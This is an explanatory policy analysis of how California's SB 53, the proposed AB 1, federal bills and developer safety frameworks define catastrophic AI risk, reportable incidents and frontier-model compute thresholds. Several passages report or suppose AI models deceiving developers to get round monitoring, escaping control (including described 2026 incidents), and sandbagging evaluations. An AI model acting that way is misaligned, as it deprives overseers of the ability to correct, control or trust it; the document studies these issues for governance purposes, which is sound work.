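The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), begins with "a foreseeable and material risk". It gives no probability, so developers must judge when a remote danger becomes material. Suppose testers ask a model 1,000 times to solve a problem that usually defeats amateur weapon makers, and it succeeds three times. The danger is foreseeable because the tests have revealed it. It could still be material despite the low success rate, because an attacker who also asked 1,000 times would have about a 95 percent chance of getting at least one correct answer, though the answer would help only if the attacker could recognise it.

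The risk must come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, which the law identifies by training compute. Because the list includes storage, a developer has to consider the theft of a model it never released. The case is harder if the thief spends a year retraining the stolen copy before doing harm with it, because the developer's poor storage made the harm possible but much of the danger may have come from the retraining.

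The developer's conduct must "materially contribute" to the harm, which is a weaker requirement than causing it, but the statute doesn't specify how much weaker. For example, a poisoner might get a toxin from a corrupt chemist and ask a model only how to store it. The model's answer was decisive if the toxin would otherwise have spoiled, but contributed almost nothing if the toxin would have lasted anyway, even though the conversation would look equally bad in court.

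Short summaries of the casualty threshold often leave out the injured. The committee's September analysis, for example, mentions "more than 50 deaths", but under the statute 10 deaths and 41 serious injuries are enough. A combination of 45 deaths and $900 million of damage is not enough, because each figure falls below its own threshold and the law provides no way to add them together. Property can be intangible, so destroyed data may count, but a fall in a company's share price does not. If an attack destroys $200 million of equipment and reduces the owner's market value by $5 billion, only the $200 million counts.

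All of this harm must arise from "a single incident". Suppose an AI agent defrauds 2,000 savers of $600,000 each over eight months, $1.2 billion in total. The July draft would have covered this as a scheme or course of conduct. Under the enacted text, the developer's lawyers can argue that each fraud was a separate incident, far below the threshold. The single-incident requirement also excludes nearly all the harms that Kasirzadeh calls accumulative, because they have no single date.

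#### The three causes

A model can meet the definition by "providing expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The phrase describes the quality of the help, not its effect. A model might give advice that any second-year student could give, but correct the one mistake that would have ruined the attack. The clause does not cover ordinary explosives, so it would not apply to a model that helped someone build a truck bomb, even if the bomb killed 200 people.

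The clause on autonomous conduct covers a model that acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The conduct must be a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Reaching the dollar figure is therefore not enough to meet this clause. Criminals who directed a model at each step of an attack that shut down a port might do $3 billion of damage, but the attack would not qualify. A borderline case is a criminal who picks the port and then clicks "approve" 400 times without reading anything, since a human was involved but hardly supervised the model.

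The list of crimes also leaves out most accidents. If the model that the ten hospitals share for drug orders miscalculated a dose and killed 60 patients, nobody would ordinarily call this murder or assault, and it wouldn't be a cyberattack. The case that best fits the financial idea of systemic risk would therefore probably not be a catastrophic risk in California. SB 1047 came closer to covering it, because its list included crimes of recklessness and gross negligence. But a court would have had to decide what recklessness means in software, which is no easier than deciding what intent means.

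The remaining cause is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Suppose an agent is adjusting the valves in a chemical plant when its user cancels the task. The cancellation gets stuck in a queue, the agent carries on for ten minutes, and escaping gas injures 60 people. The user had lost control, but "evading" suggests that the model acted to escape it. The statute leaves open whether a model can evade control by not receiving an order.

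### The exclusions and marginal risk

SB 53 excludes risk from information that is already publicly available "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The exclusion is based on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds. Suppose that out of 1,000 would-be poisoners with a library and a search engine, 10 would succeed. If 14 succeed when they also have a model, its marginal risk is the four additional successes. If the model only repeats what the library holds and 10 still succeed, its marginal risk is zero, and there is little reason to regulate it on that account.

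The exclusion compares the model's output with public sources instead of doing this subtraction, and the comparison can give the wrong result. A model might find one relevant public page among millions, translate it from Russian and explain it to a novice, so that successes rise from 10 to 14. A developer could argue that the content is substantially similar and the exclusion applies, while a regulator could reply that an explained translation is a different form. On the developer's reading, the four extra poisonings would not count. The exclusion would also fail to cover a model that adds no risk because it tells a government laboratory something unpublished that its scientists already know. The developer would then have to rely on the words "materially contribute".

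The choice of baseline is a strength of the clause. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each model adds one successful poisoner, so that the total rises from 10 to 20. Each developer can say that its model added only one success to what was already possible with its rival's model. Compared with the library alone, the last model adds ten. The statute uses the library as the baseline because it does not count another foundation model as a public source. SB 1047 was looser because it excluded only other *covered* models, so the output of a smaller model could have served as the baseline. The European Code's security rules allow comparison with rivals outright, by exempting a developer if a more capable model is already free to download.

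But the Californian baseline can still shift over time. Once people copy a model's answers onto ordinary websites, the information is publicly accessible from a source that is not a model, and later developers can cite that source.

SB 53 also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". If the US military uses a model to plan a lawful air strike that kills 80 people, the strike does not count as a catastrophe under the statute. No one can be sure in advance that the exclusion applies, because a court might decide years later that the strike was illegal. The exclusion does not cover state police or foreign militaries.

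The exclusion for other software applies where a model was part of a larger product but did not materially contribute to the harm. For example, a hacking program might use a frontier model to choose its targets and rely entirely on conventional code to break in. The model's contribution would be trivial if any list of companies would have served equally well, but considerable if it picked the one supplier whose failure would stop every hospital in the state. The exclusion probably changes few outcomes, since the main definition already requires a material contribution.

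### Critical safety incidents

Unlike a catastrophic risk, which might happen, a "critical safety incident" has already happened, and the developer must report it to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York allows 72 hours for its incident reports, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

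SB 53 recognises four kinds of incident. The July draft had the same four, but with fewer conditions.

| Incident | July 2025 draft | As enacted | Must someone be hurt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission | Always counts | Counts if it results in death or bodily injury | Yes |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Any resulting harm | Any resulting harm | No, property damage can be enough |
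| The developer loses control of a model | Counts if it causes death, injury or financial damage | Counts if it causes death or bodily injury | Yes |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, other than in a test designed to provoke this | Always counts | Counts if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No |

A developer would therefore not have to report the theft of a model's weights, however dangerous the model, until somebody was hurt. In Europe, a company that follows the Code has five days to report the same theft. SB 1047 would also have covered it, since its definition of an "artificial intelligence safety incident" included any theft of weights that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

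A single bodily injury, even a minor one, is enough to make a loss of control reportable. Suppose an agent escapes its developer's control and scrambles a hospital's records. If staff restore the records from a backup and no patient is harmed, the developer has nothing to report under this heading. If the disruption delays an operation and the delay injures a patient, the developer must report it. Whether an escape is reportable can therefore depend on how well the hospital was prepared.

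SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers has its own definitions, under which stealing a model's weights counts as an incident even if it only damages property, and even if the model is not a frontier model. This broader definition affects which employees the chapter protects, because it covers those responsible for handling the risk of such incidents, but it doesn't add to what a company has to report.

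### Should one death be enough?

On 7 December 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that analysed SB 53, introduced Assembly Bill 1 to revise it. The bill would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk to one death or serious injury, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). According to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), developers would also have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The bill would expand the list of such incidents to cover cases like the summer's losses of control. It would also require developers to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, and the state would place independent evaluators inside the largest companies.

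Wiener supports the bill and told reporters that the risks had become "so much more tangible" since 2024. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB* that California's attorney general is a co-sponsor. Mowshowitz also supports the bill but expects it to need technical corrections. The legislature can begin work on it in January.

The argument for the lower threshold is that governments should not have to rely on companies to volunteer information about dangerous failures, which is hard to dispute after the past year. Companies disclosed dozens of loss-of-control incidents in 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face. Bauer-Kahan's office says that it is unclear whether SB 53 required them to report any of these incidents, and that much of what the public knows comes from voluntary disclosure.

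The next premise is that the number of victims depends partly on luck. An agent that switches off one ventilator may have the same flaw as one that switches off a hundred, and investigators can learn about the flaw from either. Small incidents are usually more common. Suppose, for illustration, that the share of harmful incidents with at least *x* victims is 1/*x*. Out of 510 incidents with at least one victim, only 10 would have more than 50. A rule that covered all 510 would give investigators 500 extra chances to find a flaw before it caused a large disaster. This argument is plausible for autonomous agents, which may fail often and in similar ways. It is less convincing for engineered pathogens, because small outbreaks may not come before a large one.

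The argument is also weakest in assuming that the 50-person threshold keeps small incidents from being reported. SB 53 already requires a report when a loss of control injures one person. The escape from OpenAI's test environment did not clearly qualify because it is not known to have hurt anybody, and for the same reason it would not meet a threshold lowered to one death or serious injury. Lowering the threshold would help indirectly with models that deceive their developers, because more deceptions would then show an increased "catastrophic" risk. But the longer list of incidents deals directly with this year's incidents and does not depend on the casualty figure.

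Finally, the reports have to be useful enough to justify the work of writing and reading them. AB 1 reserves its strongest requirements for companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, and these companies can afford to write reports. But state officials also have to read them, and they could miss a serious warning among hundreds of minor ones.

#### The objection to the word

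Most people would call one death a tragedy but not a catastrophe. If the threshold were one victim, practically every popular model would pose a catastrophic risk, so saying that a model posed one would give the public little information. Suppose a model has 100 million users, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance in a given year of causing or suffering a serious injury in one of the ways the law lists. The expected number of injuries is ten, and the chance of no injuries is about 1 in 22,000. Ten separate injuries fall far short of the current threshold, which requires more than 50 victims in a single incident.

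Defenders of AB 1 can reply that the definition depends on the cause of harm as well as the number of people harmed. As long as the law keeps a list of causes like SB 53's, it will not cover a death from a chatbot's bad medical advice. They can also argue that legislators may define a word as they like, provided they define it clearly. But companies, journalists and other states use the word too. If California adopted a threshold of one person while New York stayed at more than 50, a company could truthfully call the same risk catastrophic in California but not in New York. And if the damage threshold remained at $1 billion, the law would treat one serious injury as equivalent to $1 billion in property damage.

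According to Mowshowitz, AB 1 also treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems, as a catastrophic risk. This process may be extremely dangerous without having injured anyone. Including it would extend the term "catastrophic risk" to a way of doing research, as well as a single serious injury.

#### Separating the report from the label

California could avoid the objection by keeping "catastrophic" for harms to more than 50 people and writing a separate list of events that developers must report. European law does roughly this. Under the Code, a single death is a serious incident that developers must report within ten days, even if it isn't classed as systemic. SB 1047 also made an incident reportable if it raised the risk of a disaster, even if it hurt no one.

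For reporting, this alternative covers everything the lower threshold would and can also include near misses with no victims. But it doesn't replace the lower threshold in the rules on assessment. Developers must study catastrophic risks before they release a model, so if the threshold stays at 50, they don't have to study how it might kill five people. Legislators who want them to do so could create a middle category, perhaps "serious risk", with its own duties. This would make the law longer but keep the meaning of "catastrophic" unchanged.

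### The same figure in Congress

Several federal proposals of 2026 use California's vocabulary. The 22 July text of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The Frontier Act*, 2026) sets a threshold of harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. The Act would have licensed private organisations review the safety arrangements of very large developers. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic's draft bill uses the same two figures.

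The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, also defines catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the draft adds a definition of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". California's SB 53 requires developers to describe their precautions and keep to them, but does not define when those precautions are good enough.

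Kyrylenko, writing in the right-wing magazine *The New American*, objects to the casualty figure by asking how many victims it takes for AI to count as a catastrophic danger, which suggests that a law with a threshold of 50 accepts the first 50 victims. This is unfair to SB 53, because developers keep their duties under other laws and the family of a single victim can still sue. The criticism works better against a law that uses the figure to decide what developers must look for, because nobody can test a model and conclude that it might kill 45 people but not 55. A developer that wants to do less work therefore has a reason to choose the lower estimate.

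A casualty threshold also leaves out harms such as a stolen election or the surveillance of a whole population. European law includes them, but sets no numerical threshold for "significant impact".

Federal lawmakers could also make the figure harder to change. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes SB 53 for providing only for an annual agency report on whether the law is out of date. That review covers the definitions of frontier models and developers, but not the definition of catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have raised its dollar figures with inflation, but SB 53's $1 billion is fixed, so it represents slightly less damage each year.

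The Great American AI Act would for three years block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), though nobody had formally introduced it as of December. DLA Piper's *US Federal* concludes that the draft could displace the frontier laws of all three states, while Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* says that laws such as Illinois's would survive. The Examiner quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project as saying the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". If DLA Piper is right, California could lower its threshold to one death but be unable to enforce it.

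## Frontier risk and the harm thresholds of AI developers

"Frontier risk" is risk from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The term identifies the source of a harm but not its size. It applies whether a frontier model drafts a faulty lease that loses a tenant a deposit or helps somebody start a pandemic. The American state laws therefore need to define both "frontier model", to determine which models they cover, and "catastrophic risk", with its figure of more than 50 people, to determine which harms they cover.

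### From a warning to a number

The phrase "frontier AI" is older than OpenAI's use of it, although Jack Stilgoe, who took part in Britain's AI Safety Summit of 2023, credited the company with coining it. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023) traces the phrase to 2018, when *China Daily* reported a minister's promise to tackle "key and frontier AI-related science issues". At that time it meant little more than "cutting-edge".

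Danger became part of the definition of frontier models on 6 July 2023, when Markus Anderljung and many co-authors, some of them from OpenAI, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that might be dangerous enough to pose "severe risks to public safety". They argued that such models needed their own rules because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse is hard to prevent after release, and it is hard to stop the abilities from spreading.

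Three weeks later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its definition of frontier models covered large models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this definition excludes every existing model, because none can exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones.

The British government used both ideas within a few weeks. In September 2023 it explained the new name of its Frontier AI Taskforce with the definition that mentions danger. By October it had chosen another definition, which appears in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* and covers highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of today's most advanced ones. Representatives of 28 countries attended the November summit at Bletchley Park, which produced the Bletchley Declaration,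 according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The Bletchley Declaration and the safety of frontier AI*. The government kept the October definition for the 2024 Seoul summit, and *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* adopts it from there. The AI Act also uses "match or exceed" for high-impact capabilities.

California then replaced the comparison with a number.

| Definition | What makes a model "frontier" | Does it mention danger? |
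|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and co-authors, July 2023 | High capability, possibly enough to threaten public safety | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | Capability beyond that of the best existing models | No |
| UK government, October 2023 | Capability equal to or beyond that of the best models | No |
| SB 53, September 2025 | More than 10²⁶ training operations | No |

The 2023 paper's definition of a frontier model excludes harmless models, however advanced. SB 53's definition can include them, so the law has to address danger separately.

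### The 10²⁶ threshold

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, ten times the figure at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, also used 10²⁶ (DLA Piper, 2025). SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material changes. A company that uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations on the original run and 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning has therefore trained a frontier model.

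The law's computing threshold is hard to apply when two companies train the same model in turn. Suppose a start-up downloads a free model that took 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.01 × 10²⁶, which is over the threshold, so the result is a frontier model. But most of the law's duties fall on a "frontier developer", which AGORA's copy of the text defines as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on the model to meet the threshold. The start-up used a fiftieth of that amount, and the original company stayed just below it. On this reading, the frontier model has no frontier developer. A court could instead attribute the total to the start-up, but the Legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

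By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition so that it still applies to models at the frontier. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. It must also consider federal and international thresholds. Compute is a predictable and simple measure, since a developer plans and pays for it beforehand, but it is hard to verify because outsiders rarely see how much the developer paid.

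The department can only recommend changes to the definitions. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general change them by regulation, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains, but the enacted law leaves any change to the Legislature. This protects developers from sudden changes, but the threshold may lag behind the technology.

### Dangerous models away from the frontier

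Suppose a model is the best in the world in 2026 at guiding novices through laboratory work, but five rivals are better by 2027. Under the British definition it is no longer a frontier model, even though it gives the same answers as before. It is still one in California, where the definition depends on the number of operations used to train it, which does not change. The yearly review could lead the Legislature to raise the threshold to 10²⁷ operations to keep pace with new models, and the old model would then no longer be covered there either.

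A model can become more or less dangerous as it ages. A developer may cut an old model's price or let anyone download it, which puts it within reach of more attackers. But defenders with newer models can find and repair the software flaws that the old one exploits. Defenders have less of this advantage in biology, where a vaccine takes far longer to distribute than a software patch. The Legislature recognized part of this problem, finding that models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary. For now, SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents with foundation models below the threshold.

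Training a small biology model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of genetic data would take about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹², or 6 × 10²², operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold. Lowering the threshold alone wouldn't bring it under the law, because SB 53 also requires a foundation model to be "designed for generality of output". A model designed only to propose proteins would fall outside the law even if its developer used 10²⁷ operations to train it. The drug-discovery model that suggested 40,000 possible chemical weapons was specialised in this way. A legislature that wanted to cover such models would need a separate rule, based on their training data or on what they can produce.

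Tools and extra computation at run time cause a different problem because they can make a model more capable after training. Engineers estimate that a language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes. A thousand copies of a model with 100 billion parameters could therefore each produce 10 million tokens of reasoning about one problem, using a total of 2 × 10²¹ operations. Training the same model on 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10²⁴ operations, 4,500 times as many. The thousand copies might find a security flaw that one copy would miss, but SB 53 does not count the operations they perform.

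OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold to a "tool-augmented model", and the company rated Astra on what it can do with the right tools and access. A rating of this kind can go out of date if somebody writes a better tool, even if the model itself doesn't change.

### Compute, benchmarks and perplexity

Regulators who dislike compute as a measure could rank models by benchmark scores instead. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme. It measures performance directly, it can let the model use tools, and an outsider with access to the model can repeat it. But a developer can't use it to find out before training whether the law will apply, and it stops distinguishing between models once several get nearly everything right.

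Which model is ahead also depends on the choice of tasks. If one model scores 90 in cybersecurity and 60 in biology, and another scores 60 in cybersecurity and 90 in biology, their averages are equal but each leads in one of the dangerous subjects, so there may be several frontiers. A model could also score low on purpose, which OpenAI calls sandbagging and treats as a subject for further research.

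On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different measure, perplexity, to be used alongside other tests. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. For each token in a passage, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The formula for *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ is

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

If a model assigns three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity on the same text.

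OpenAI wants developers to agree on successive limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to show at each limit that their safeguards are adequate before going further. It argues that a laboratory that slows down alone loses ground to competitors, whereas under a shared rule each one knows what its rivals must do. OpenAI published its own perplexity scores over time as a start. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves the exact threshold open.

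Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's figures and offering to collaborate. Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is the most serious for a safety rule, because reinforcement learning can make a model better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its model became more dangerous.

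Even an honest comparison of perplexity can mislead, because developers divide text into tokens differently. If one model's tokens are half as long as another's and both models give a passage the same probability, the first model divides the passage into twice as many tokens, and its perplexity is the square root of the other's, for example 4 instead of 16. Measuring per character would solve this, but not the larger problem that two models with equal perplexity may contain very different amounts of information about viruses.

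Compute is still the most practical of the three measures for deciding in advance which companies must file paperwork, but a benchmark in the dangerous subject is the most informative about whether a particular model is dangerous.

### Should the word go?

*The harms of terminology* (Helfrich, 2024) argues that people should reject the term "frontier AI" because of the harm it does. According to *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024), Americans used talk of a frontier to justify seizing land and exploiting the people who lived on it. The essay warns that the metaphor could justify similar behavior in AI by presenting it as open territory for whoever arrives first.

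This is a fair criticism of an advertisement, but it carries less weight against SB 53, under which frontier developers have duties and can be fined. Making Science Public also notes that the 2023 definitions turned the old image of bold exploration into something closer to a warning of "danger ahead". Still, companies may enjoy the label, because "frontier developer" sounds like a distinction.

A second complaint is about which risks get attention. Stilgoe said that Britain had let the industry set the agenda for its summit, and AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* called the emphasis on frontier risks disappointing, because whoever gets attention also gets power. The word "frontier" does favour certain subjects, since a summit on frontier AI will tend to discuss what the newest models might do next and has no obvious place for an old program that wrongly cuts off people's benefits. *Concepts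 in Advanced AI Governance* makes the general point that terms can affect policy agendas and how well laws can be enforced.

The argument for keeping the word "frontier" is that people need a name for the newest and most capable models. Nobody has much experience with these models, so nobody knows all they can do, which is a good reason to test them first. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* finds "frontier AI" very helpful for this purpose but warns that governance should not stop there. "Most advanced models" would serve the same purpose without the history attached to "frontier". In a statute, though, a numerical threshold determines which models are covered, so changing the label would not change the law's coverage. Using "frontier risk" as a synonym for "severe risk" is the habit most worth dropping, because it leads people to overlook severe risks from older models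 and small biology models.

### What developers call the harm

Developers set out how they manage these risks in safety frameworks, which use different terms for the harm. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Meta's Frontier AI Framework concern catastrophic risks or outcomes, while Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework concerns severe harm. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, has published a template that any developer may copy, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), but says that it does not represent METR's recommendations.

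| Framework | Word for the harm | Name for the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Catastrophic | Capability Thresholds (the safeguards they trigger are AI Safety Level Standards) |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Severe | Critical Capability Levels |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Catastrophic | High and Critical |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Severe | High and Critical |
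| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Systemic, severe | Tiers 1 to 3 |
| METR, template | Systemic, catastrophic | Risk tiers |

The numerical thresholds vary more than the wording. OpenAI set a high threshold for severe harm, thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so that the worst risks would get proportionate attention. It says its safeguards also address lesser harms. OpenAI's governance framework uses California's figures of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Under METR's template, a chemical or biological attack causes mass casualties if it kills more than 100 people.

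"Critical" is a confusing term because its meaning differs between SB 1047, SB 53 and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In SB 1047, a "critical harm" was a harm above a certain size. In SB 53, a "critical safety incident" is an event that a developer must report, and it may have injured only one person. In the Preparedness Framework, a "Critical" capability creates a qualitatively new kind of threat with no ready precedent, while a "High" capability significantly increases an existing threat. The two levels therefore differ in how new the route to harm is. For example, a familiar virus and a novel one might kill the same number of people, but only the ability to help with the novel one would be Critical.

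### From capability to harm

Because developers cannot safely run an experiment to see whether a model kills thousands of people, they test whether it has capabilities that could lead to that result, and act if it does. SB 53 makes this approach part of the law. The statute defines the catastrophe, but large developers choose their own thresholds for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could cause one.

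To set its High threshold for biology, OpenAI starts with severe harm and identifies a way it could happen, such as a terrorist attack with a known pathogen. It then asks what a model would have to do to make the attack much more likely. OpenAI's answer is that the model would have to give a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered, and this becomes the threshold. The company designs tests that approximate this ability and decides in advance which scores indicate that a model may have reached the threshold. Experts examine the doubtful cases.

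At the High threshold, OpenAI will not release a model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, and under the 2025 text it will halt further development until it has specified suitable standards. No model had reached the Critical level when that text was written. By August 2026 Astra was near it, and OpenAI was adding monitoring with a compute overhead of about 20 percent, as Constantin reported.

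OpenAI's two frameworks connect capability to harm only loosely. The governance framework describes Tier 2 and Tier 3 for biology and cyberattack in almost the same words that the Preparedness Framework uses for High and Critical. Yet the governance framework covers harms that begin at just over 50 deaths, while the Preparedness Framework covers harms that begin in the thousands. Their economic figures differ by a factor of hundreds. If OpenAI had derived its capability thresholds from the size of the harm, the lower harm figure should have produced lower thresholds. The thresholds describe points at which models become noticeably more useful to an attacker, and they would probably be the same if the harm figure were 500.

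This need not be a mistake, because the same help can lead to harms of very different sizes. Suppose 100 people try to make a weapon, and a model raises the number who succeed from one to three. The model has added 40 deaths if each success kills 20 people, and 40,000 if each kills 20,000. A test of how much the model helps a novice can't distinguish between these cases unless it also specifies the weapon. The number of attackers and the safeguards matter just as much, and neither is a property of the model.

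A test can also mismeasure the ability it is meant to assess. A model may answer written questions about laboratory work perfectly and still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. OpenAI says that a high score does not prove that a model has reached a threshold, though a low score can help rule it out. It also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. This approach is cautious as long as low scores are reliable, which they aren't if the testers gave the model poor tools or the model deliberately underperformed. For this reason, OpenAI regards a single set of results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

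METR's template puts even more steps between the harm and the test for biology. The harm is more than 100 deaths, and the capability is expert-level guidance that makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed. To decide whether a model has this capability, a developer compares its scores on substitute tests with those of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The developers of those models had applied stricter safeguards as a precaution, because the models might have reached the threshold. A new model would therefore be presumed to have the capability because it scored like models that had not been shown to have it. The template allows laboratory evidence to overturn this presumption, which is sensible, since otherwise one company's precaution would be treated as proof about other companies' models.

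Thresholds for other risks are easier to measure and further from any harm. A model reaches METR's cybersecurity tier when it succeeds half the time on challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes a model that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. A model can meet this threshold without hurting anyone, but OpenAI is concerned that new risks would arise faster than it could notice and control them.

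Requiring a risk to be measurable can exclude serious harms. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if it can identify a plausible path to severe harm and build a test of that path. It places nuclear and radiological threats in a lower research category, and explains in its governance framework that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. The obstacles to building a bomb are a good reason to expect little help from a chatbot, but a company's lack of clearance to test for a harm does not make that harm smaller.

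A threshold protects people only if the developer notices in time that the model has crossed it. The break-in at Hugging Face went unmonitored because the developer had underestimated the model's capability and had not put in place the safeguard it turned out to need. The Preparedness Framework had warned a year earlier that a model able to get around such controls could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk.

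### One text for Brussels and Sacramento

A company that sells in Europe and California has to describe its precautions under both sets of rules, and can do so in one document. METR's template refers to "catastrophic risks" in its opening and to evaluating "systemic risks" in its summary. A key marks which passages come from the European Code, from SB 53, or from neither. OpenAI's governance framework uses "systemic" to cover both laws and has no such key, so readers must work out which law each sentence is meant to satisfy.

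The European and Californian rules share much of their content. Both cover weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, so an engineer can use the same test results for either regulator. Harmful manipulation is not among California's three causes and appears only in the European rules. Developers need to take more care with the casualty figures. OpenAI's definition gives more than 50 fatalities as an example, whereas SB 53 also counts serious injuries, so an attack that killed 10 people and gravely injured 60 would meet the statute but not OpenAI's example. The definition is still not narrower than the law, because the word "including" precedes the example. METR's tier for mass casualties dates from August 2025, before SB 53 passed. A developer that copied it unchanged would have no tier for a weapon likely to kill 70 people, which is a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

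The choice of word can have legal consequences too. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If OpenAI announced that a model's "systemic" risks were acceptable, then under its own definition that would be a statement about catastrophic risk in California, even if it was written only with EU law in mind.

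## Terms from safety engineering

Terms such as "hazard", "critical" and "safety case" had settled meanings in safety engineering long before AI developers used them. Safety engineers try to prevent fatal accidents involving aircraft, weapons and chemical plants. In their standards, "catastrophic" can mean a single death, and there is usually a limit on how often such an event may happen.

### Severity classes and the risk matrix

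The US Department of Defense's main safety standard for equipment is *System Safety* (2012), which engineers call MIL-STD-882E. AcqNotes, a defence procurement guide, lists a version dated September 2023. The 2012 text defines a hazard as "a real or potential condition" that could lead to a mishap, and a mishap as "an event or series of events resulting in unintentional death, injury", illness, or damage to property or the environment. It defines risk as a combination of the mishap's severity and probability, much as the AI Act does.

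Engineers assign each hazard to one of four severity categories. Any one of the results in a row is enough.

| Category | People | Environment | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant, irreversible impact | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Significant, reversible impact | $1 million to $10 million |
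| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Moderate, reversible impact | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Minimal impact | Under $100,000 |

They then estimate the probability and read the level of risk from a matrix.

| Probability over the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
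| Frequent: likely to happen often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: will happen several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: likely to happen sometime | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: unlikely but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: may well never happen | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Suppose an AI agent adjusts ventilators in a hospital, and a wrong setting could kill a patient. The hazard is catastrophic, and if the mishap is remote, the risk is Serious. An alarm and an alert nurse might make the mishap improbable, which would lower the risk to Medium. The hazard would still be catastrophic, because "catastrophic" describes only how bad the result would be.

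Bauer-Kahan's proposal to call one death catastrophic matches the military standard's usage. The standard's threshold can be this low because its matrix also accounts for probability, so a catastrophic hazard can fall into any of three risk levels.

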